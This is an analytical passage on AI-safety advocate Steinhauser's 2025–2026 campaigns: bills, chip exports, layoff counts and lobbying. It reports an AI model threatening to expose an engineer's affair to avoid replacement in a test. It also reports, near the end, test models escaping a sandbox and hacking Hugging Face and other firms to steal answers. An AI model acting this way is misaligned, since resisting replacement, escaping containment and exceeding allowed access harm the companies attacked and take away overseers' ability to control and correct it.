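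Steinhauser opposed the bill the day it came out. *Advocates Warn Against Ted Cruz's Industry-Friendly 'Sandbox' for AI*, in the progressive outlet Common Dreams, quoted his statement that the companies had failed "again and again" to make safety a priority and that the bill would remove oversight they needed. He made a longer case to conservatives in American Thinker's *Who gets to play in the AI sandbox?* (2025), where he emphasized federal power more. He asked whether the science office would publish its decisions and reasons, how it would decide that a regulation was a burden, and whether the company or the government would be liable if someone was harmed because of a waiver.

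The liability question is the best of these, because a company could claim that the government had approved what it did. Steinhauser also objected to giving so much power to the office's director, Michael Kratsios, who he said had long-standing ties to Big Tech and stood to benefit from the industry's gains. Kratsios had worked for the AI company Scale AI, so the ties were real, but Steinhauser gave no evidence that Kratsios would profit.

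Steinhauser said that a waiver would last two years "with the possibility of renewal", but he left out the details that would have helped him most. A public advocacy group quoted by Biometric Update said that a waiver would count as approved if an agency did not respond within 90 days, that extensions could stretch it to ten years, and that the director could overrule an agency that had refused one.

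He spent more time on the states, warning that federal waivers might interfere with their laws. The bill was about federal regulations, so his warning fits it less well than Cruz's wider plan, which included countering "burdensome" state rules. Steinhauser didn't object to the idea of sandboxes, and recommended that states set up their own, as Texas had.

The bill again set him against old allies. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework* includes Meta, Microsoft and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, but also Americans for Tax Reform and Americans for Prosperity. Americans for Prosperity grew out of the same organization as FreedomWorks, where Steinhauser once worked. Activists who had fought federal regulation for years had an obvious reason to like a bill that waived some of it.

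Steinhauser cited two scandals involving children to argue that the companies didn't deserve waivers. The parents of a teenager who died by suicide had sued OpenAI, and Meta was being criticized for policies that let its chatbots have "sensual" conversations with children. He stated as fact that ChatGPT had given the boy instructions, though this was then only an allegation in the lawsuit, and OpenAI has since denied that it caused the death. Meta said the passages about children were mistakes and that it had removed them.

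He treated both cases as evidence of bad character, but they are different kinds of failure. Meta's was a bad decision by its staff, who had put the permission in writing. OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to help users harm themselves, so if the parents are right, the system did something its developers had tried to prevent. That is a small and very sad example of the control problem that worries AI safety researchers. He could have used it to explain the problem to conservative readers, many of whom are parents, but in *American Thinker* he mentioned superintelligence only once, as something the companies would eventually build.

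### The interviews

Much less is on record about what Steinhauser said on the air in 2025. *Alliance for Secure AI*, an online encyclopedia entry, lists two appearances in Texas from before mid-September. NBC 5 in Dallas–Fort Worth had him on its politics program under the title "Straight out of science fiction: group forms to limit harms of artificial intelligence". Texas Standard, a statewide public radio news show, called its segment "AI regulation draws support from both sides of the political aisle". On November 6 he returned to the subject of China, which he had left out of the September op-ed, when he went on the Steve Gruber Show, a conservative talk program, to discuss Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in South Korea the week before.

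These titles and topics show that he was reaching both general audiences in his home state and conservatives elsewhere, but they leave out what he argued and whether any host challenged him.

Other staff gave interviews too. NewsTalkSTL's *Riki Parikh-Policy Director at The Alliance for Secure AI* (2025) is a 17-minute St. Louis radio segment from December 2. The station said Parikh could discuss the Genesis Mission, a White House project to speed up science with AI. That month, Steinhauser told The Texas Tribune that his state's AI law was a necessary step to "pump the brakes".

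His fullest remarks on the control problem from these months are in the promotional profile in International Business Times. The writer mentions that some AI models had manipulated, deceived and threatened users in tests, and Steinhauser adds, "This is not science fiction." The best-known example that year was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being replaced, in a test Anthropic had designed to leave the model few other options. The test shows that a model can behave this way, but not how often one would in ordinary use.

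Steinhauser then said that people should be sure they can keep a system more intelligent than themselves aligned with human values, and that "right now, we don't know that we can." The writer didn't ask him how people could find out or what companies should do in the meantime.

The same profile shows why the polls he cited without naming needed checking. It cites a 2024 Pew study as finding that 52 percent of Americans believe AI will do more harm than good, up from 38 percent two years earlier. Those numbers match surveys from 2023 and 2022 in which Pew asked whether people felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. A person can be more concerned than excited and still expect AI to do more good than harm.

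## December 2025 to December 2026: disputes with the White House, a count of lost jobs and a call to investigate OpenAI

### The order against state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, five months after the Senate threw out the moratorium, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president can't repeal state laws himself, so *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in the Federal Register, directs the Attorney General to form a task force solely to challenge them and the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones. States with laws on the list would lose some federal broadband money, much as they might have under Cruz's version of the moratorium.

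Trump argued that 50 sets of rules are hard to comply with, particularly for start-ups, and that some states regulate business beyond their own borders. He also objected to a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force AI models to give false answers so that no group comes out worse than another. He wanted Congress to pass one light national standard, and presented the order as a way to hold back the worst state laws until it did.

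The Alliance opposed the order, according to *Alliance for Secure AI*, and Steinhauser attacked it in an op-ed for The Fulcrum, *President Trump Should Put America's AI Interests First*. The op-ed is undated, but he must have written it between mid-December and late March, because the order was already in force and David Sacks was still the White House's AI adviser when he wrote it.

He repeated his argument from June that states are laboratories of democracy, and pointed out that Republican legislatures in Florida and Texas were among those passing AI laws. He didn't answer the complaint about start-ups or the one about state borders, which George P. Bush had also made during the fight over the moratorium.

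He also wrote that parents were worried about chatbots and youth suicide, but he missed a detail that would have helped his case. Trump's promise to leave state child safety laws alone covers only his proposal to Congress. Nothing in the order stops the task force from suing a state over such a law in the meantime.

### Selling chips to China

The op-ed also criticized Trump's December decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. The H200 is far more powerful than the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay under earlier export limits. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, sets out Sacks's reasoning. He argued that Chinese companies that can't buy American chips buy from Huawei and other domestic makers, who use the business to catch up, while selling to them keeps Chinese AI running on American hardware and gives Washington some leverage over it. The Treasury would also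 collect 25 percent on the chips. Supporters added that the H200 wasn't America's most advanced chip, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026).

Steinhauser replied that Trump was giving Xi Jinping America's best technology so that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, could make money. This doesn't answer Sacks's argument that China will get chips from somebody. The number of chips is a better objection. The administration capped the sales, but Khawam writes that the cap would still allow nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what Chinese factories were likely to produce in 2026. That would roughly triple China's supply. On the other side, Beijing told its technology companies to pause their orders, which suggests that it did fear becoming dependent, though some analysts thought it was only bargaining.

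Steinhauser wanted Trump to commit to the AI OVERWATCH Act, which he described as giving Congress oversight of chip sales. This oversight would work as it does for arms exports. The Commerce Department would have to notify two committees at least 30 days before approving a sale of chips like the H200 to China, and Congress could pass a resolution to block the sale, though the president could veto the resolution. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 such resolutions against arms sales, and none has stopped a sale.

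Other parts of the bill are stronger than he suggested. They would cancel existing licenses, ban sales of the most powerful chips, and freeze new licenses until the administration sent Congress a strategy for keeping America's lead in AI.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act 42 to 2 in January, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). In July Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, announced in his office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that he had got it into the Senate's annual defense bill. He said the act would "reinforce President Trump's policy", although its purpose is to let Congress overrule the president. The act wasn't yet law. *Tech* (2026), a news item on Banks' site, reported that Democrats had just voted against opening debate on the defense bill because of its cost and the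 war with Iran.

### Blaming the advisers

Steinhauser handled Trump much as Banks did. He called the president a "shrewd political operator" who clearly wanted to treat AI with urgency but had the wrong people around him. In his telling, Sacks had lobbied Trump, Huang had profited, and Trump could put everything right by listening to his own voters. This meant a reader who admires Trump could oppose two of his decisions without opposing him.

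It's good politics but a doubtful account of what happened. Trump himself signed the order and advertised the 25 percent payment on social media. The Fulcrum is also a strange choice of outlet, since it is a nonpartisan site about repairing American democracy and probably has few readers in the MAGA movement.

The MAGA movement was also less united than Steinhauser made out. His two examples of the base's reaction to the chip sales were Steve Bannon and Nikki Haley, and Haley had run against Trump for the 2024 nomination. Laura Loomer and around a dozen other conservative influencers attacked the OVERWATCH Act within two days of each other in very similar posts, two of which shared a typo. Khawam reports that several of the accounts had ties to a public relations firm that had previously run undisclosed paid campaigns. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican who wrote the bill, accused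 Nvidia of paying the influencers, but no one has established who did.

Steinhauser also wrote that Sacks stood to gain personally. He had stronger evidence for this than for a similar claim he made about Michael Kratsios in September. Sacks had sold some of his technology holdings, but he and his venture capital firm kept more than 400 investments in companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public (2025). He held them under ethics waivers that Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert, called a sham. Trump said start-ups would benefit most from fewer state laws, and venture capitalists invest in start-ups. This establishes a conflict of interest, though Sacks may well have given the same advice without it.

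The op-ed is muddled about what America should aim for. Early on, Steinhauser criticized the administration for promoting AI dominance "at all costs", but later he complained that Sacks was weakening the country's ability to dominate AI. Both criticisms would please a conservative who dislikes Silicon Valley and China, but someone worried about losing control of AI has to decide whether winning the race is the goal or part of the danger.

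Sacks left on March 26, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *David Sacks is no longer the White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2026), but the fight over state laws continued. In June the Alliance and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI safeguards, helped organize a letter in which more than 200 state lawmakers asked Congress to reject preemption in a draft House bill. The nonprofit lists The Hill's report on the letter in *In the News*.

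### JobLoss.ai

In the second week of March 2026 the Alliance launched JobLoss.ai, a website that counts layoffs connected with AI. The count begins on January 1, 2025 and relies on reports from major news outlets. The Alliance puts each layoff in one of three categories, which Michalewski (2026), in *Four tools that measure AI's impact on the job market*, describes along with the site's running total:

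- Explicit: the company itself cited AI or automation in an official statement.
- Blamed: credible media named AI as the main cause, whatever the company said.
- Mixed: AI came up alongside other reasons for the cuts.

The last category has the loosest criteria. Strange (2026) notes in *MAN AND ROBOTS* that it includes layoffs where AI wasn't the leading cause. If a retailer cuts 1,000 jobs because sales are down and mentions that new software will help it cope, the layoff qualifies, and the rule provides no way to work out how many of those jobs the software replaced.

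The count of lost jobs stood at more than 68,000 in the United States around March. On April 6 Steinhauser gave a worldwide figure of more than 90,000, and before the end of April it had passed 127,000, according to *Alliance for Secure AI*. Such a large increase within weeks could come from a few very large layoffs, or from the Alliance adding older ones.

Steinhauser used the 90,000 figure in an op-ed for The Washington Times (2026), a conservative newspaper. He told readers that the number had been about 2,000 a year earlier, an increase of 4,400 percent, and that the trend was "moving in only one direction". But the figure is a running total, so it can only rise. The count was three months old when it stood at 2,000, so he was comparing three months of layoffs with fifteen. Monthly layoffs rose from roughly 700 to roughly 7,300, about eleven times as many. He could have cited that steep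 rise without misleading anyone, though some of it must reflect companies and reporters mentioning AI more often.

He also wrote that AI could destroy an estimated 300 million jobs worldwide. He cited no source, but the number matches a 2023 Goldman Sachs estimate of how many full-time jobs were exposed to automation. Goldman expected AI to take over part of the work in most of those jobs without replacing the worker.

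The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* reports a separate count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which found that companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026. That is about 17,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in a typical month. But AI's share of the cuts that Challenger tracks rose from 5 percent in 2025 to 13 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to Search Engine Journal.

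Challenger's figure covers six months and relies on what employers said, while the Alliance's covered 16 months and also used what journalists said, so neither can serve as an exact check on the other. Even close agreement wouldn't prove much, because both counts depend heavily on the reasons companies give.

Those reasons are unreliable because, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI Layoff Announcements Are a Poor Proxy for AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) points out, companies have motives both to exaggerate AI's part and to hide it. An executive who hired too many people would rather tell investors about efficiency than admit the mistake, which critics call "AI washing". When Jack Dorsey cut about 4,000 jobs at his payments company Block, roughly 40 percent of its staff, he gave AI as part of the reason, and some people didn't believe him. A company that fears bad publicity, however,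 will leave AI out of its explanation for layoffs.

Even an honest statement about the cause of layoffs can be ambiguous. Steinhauser's main example was Meta, which he said had hinted at firing 15,000 people while raising its spending on AI. If Meta is cutting staff to pay for data centers, AI is a cause of the layoffs, but no AI system is doing those people's work. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, said companies were moving money into AI "at the expense of jobs", and that the replacement of workers by AI was visible mostly in technology companies, where AI can write code.

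Layoff counts also leave out the jobs AI creates. Semafor's *AI is not yet driving US job losses* (2026) reported in September that American employment figures showed no surge in losses from AI, and that The Economist put the number of new jobs at one million. But a firm that stops hiring graduates doesn't announce a layoff, so Steinhauser's count may omit the people he worries about most.

JobLoss.ai is useful as a list of what employers and reporters have said, with the categories kept separate. Steinhauser used its total to measure AI's effect on jobs, but the total isn't reliable enough for that.

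### The Daily Wire on military AI

That summer Steinhauser wrote about AI in the armed forces in *Will Investing In AI Cost Us Our Humanity?*, an opinion piece for the conservative Daily Wire. He began with the administration's promise to give soldiers and intelligence officers the best AI "while ensuring their responsible use". He stressed the last two words and said that the industry's allies in government often ignore them. According to the subtitle, America shouldn't have to choose between national defense and human dignity.

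He attributed the promise to an executive order, but it comes from the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a national security memorandum that Trump signed in June. A separate executive order on AI and cybersecurity came out the same month. As in The Fulcrum, Steinhauser sided with the president against people around him, this time by holding them to the president's words.

Trump set some requirements for "responsible use". He wanted military systems to be steerable and controllable, kept commanders accountable for them, and ordered a new directive on autonomy in weapons. He also required companies to get approval before disabling or changing a system that troops depend on. The White House promised that national security agencies would never use AI for unlawful surveillance of Americans. That promise is weaker than it sounds, because the government had argued that the NSA program Steinhauser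 warned Townhall's readers about in 2025 was lawful.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company whose website lets people share AI models, announced that an autonomous AI agent seemed to have attacked its systems. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that the agent was its own.

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. The models included the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased one. OpenAI had removed their guardrails for the test and put them in a sandbox, a closed environment that was supposed to have no route to the internet. On one task, the models looked for existing solutions instead of working out their own. They broke out of the sandbox, got online and hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers, though no one had told them to. They also broke into other companies,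 and OpenAI took several days to notice. Anthropic then checked its own records and found that Claude models had hacked three organizations from supposedly sealed environments, as early as April.

On July 30 Steinhauser and Brad Carson, a former congressman who is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, sent Trump a letter with 13 other signers. The others included staff of the progressive groups Public Citizen and Demand Progress Action, and Nate Soares, who has argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, they called the break-in a "warning shot". They asked the administration to work with independent auditors to investigate how it happened and whether OpenAI's safeguards and reporting were good enough, and then to write clear rules for judging the risks of advanced AI.

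Loss of control had been the weakest part of Steinhauser's campaign for a year, and he had mostly left it out. Now he could point to companies that had been hacked by software whose developers didn't want it to do so. The letter states that advanced models can act in ways their developers don't intend and that existing safeguards may not prevent this.

The incident only partly fits the definition. The models acted against OpenAI's intentions, but OpenAI could stop them once it knew. They also had no larger goal than a good score, and they were in a hacking test with their guardrails off, which is not how the public uses them. The delay is worrying because OpenAI couldn't correct the models during the several days it was unaware of the problem, and a more capable model might evade detection for longer.

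The signers asked for more than the Alliance had in July 2025, when it told Trump that voluntary standards were the best path. They wanted rules on testing models before release and government oversight of the riskiest releases. A rule about releases would have come too late here, because one of these models hadn't been released and both escaped during a safety test. The signers' request for transparency about what companies build and test internally would apply much better to this case.

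They credited OpenAI with reporting the incident diligently and thanked Trump for his work on AI risk. They also sent a copy to Kratsios, whom Steinhauser had accused the previous September of standing to profit from the industry.

The Washington Post covered the letter on the day it went out, and members of Congress soon pressed OpenAI too. A Republican and a Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee asked for a briefing, according to *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, published by the committee's Democrats. On August 10 Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led dozens of members in demanding more information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies replied, but the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) reported on September 2 that he found OpenAI's answer insufficient because OpenAI hadn't released the logs.

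Then Josh Hawley, one of the allies Steinhauser had named in his first Townhall piece, opened an investigation through a Senate subcommittee, Axios reported on September 10. He wanted OpenAI's internal communications by October 1. Outside auditors had already published a report on the break-in, but Hawley said OpenAI had given them too little access. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published its own detailed report, according to CyberScoop.

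This is close to what Steinhauser and Carson had asked for, though they had written to the president and this came from Congress. They probably didn't cause it. An AI company's models had hacked several other companies, which was reason enough for a senator to take an interest, and Hawley cited warnings from AI researchers that same week.

### Other groups' money

By then the Alliance was spending much less than some other groups in its field. Its launch advertising in 2025 cost six figures. In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an older nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, began a campaign that could spend up to $8 million. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, says it would start in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Its ads praise the hands that built America and say that a machine can't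 take pride in a day's work, which is close to Steinhauser's message about jobs.

Public First Action went further and spent money on advertising for politicians. The Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* reports that the group began with more than $7 million of advertising featuring Hawley, Senators Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody, and Representative Byron Donalds, all of whom had backed AI safeguards. Even these sums are small compared with the $100 million that the industry's main super PAC had announced in 2025.

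American law forbids a charity of the Alliance's type to support or oppose candidates, so it couldn't have copied Public First Action however much money it raised. It can buy ads about issues, publish a layoff count, organize letters and place op-eds. Steinhauser used to run campaigns for a living, but in an election year he had to leave campaigning for or against candidates to others.
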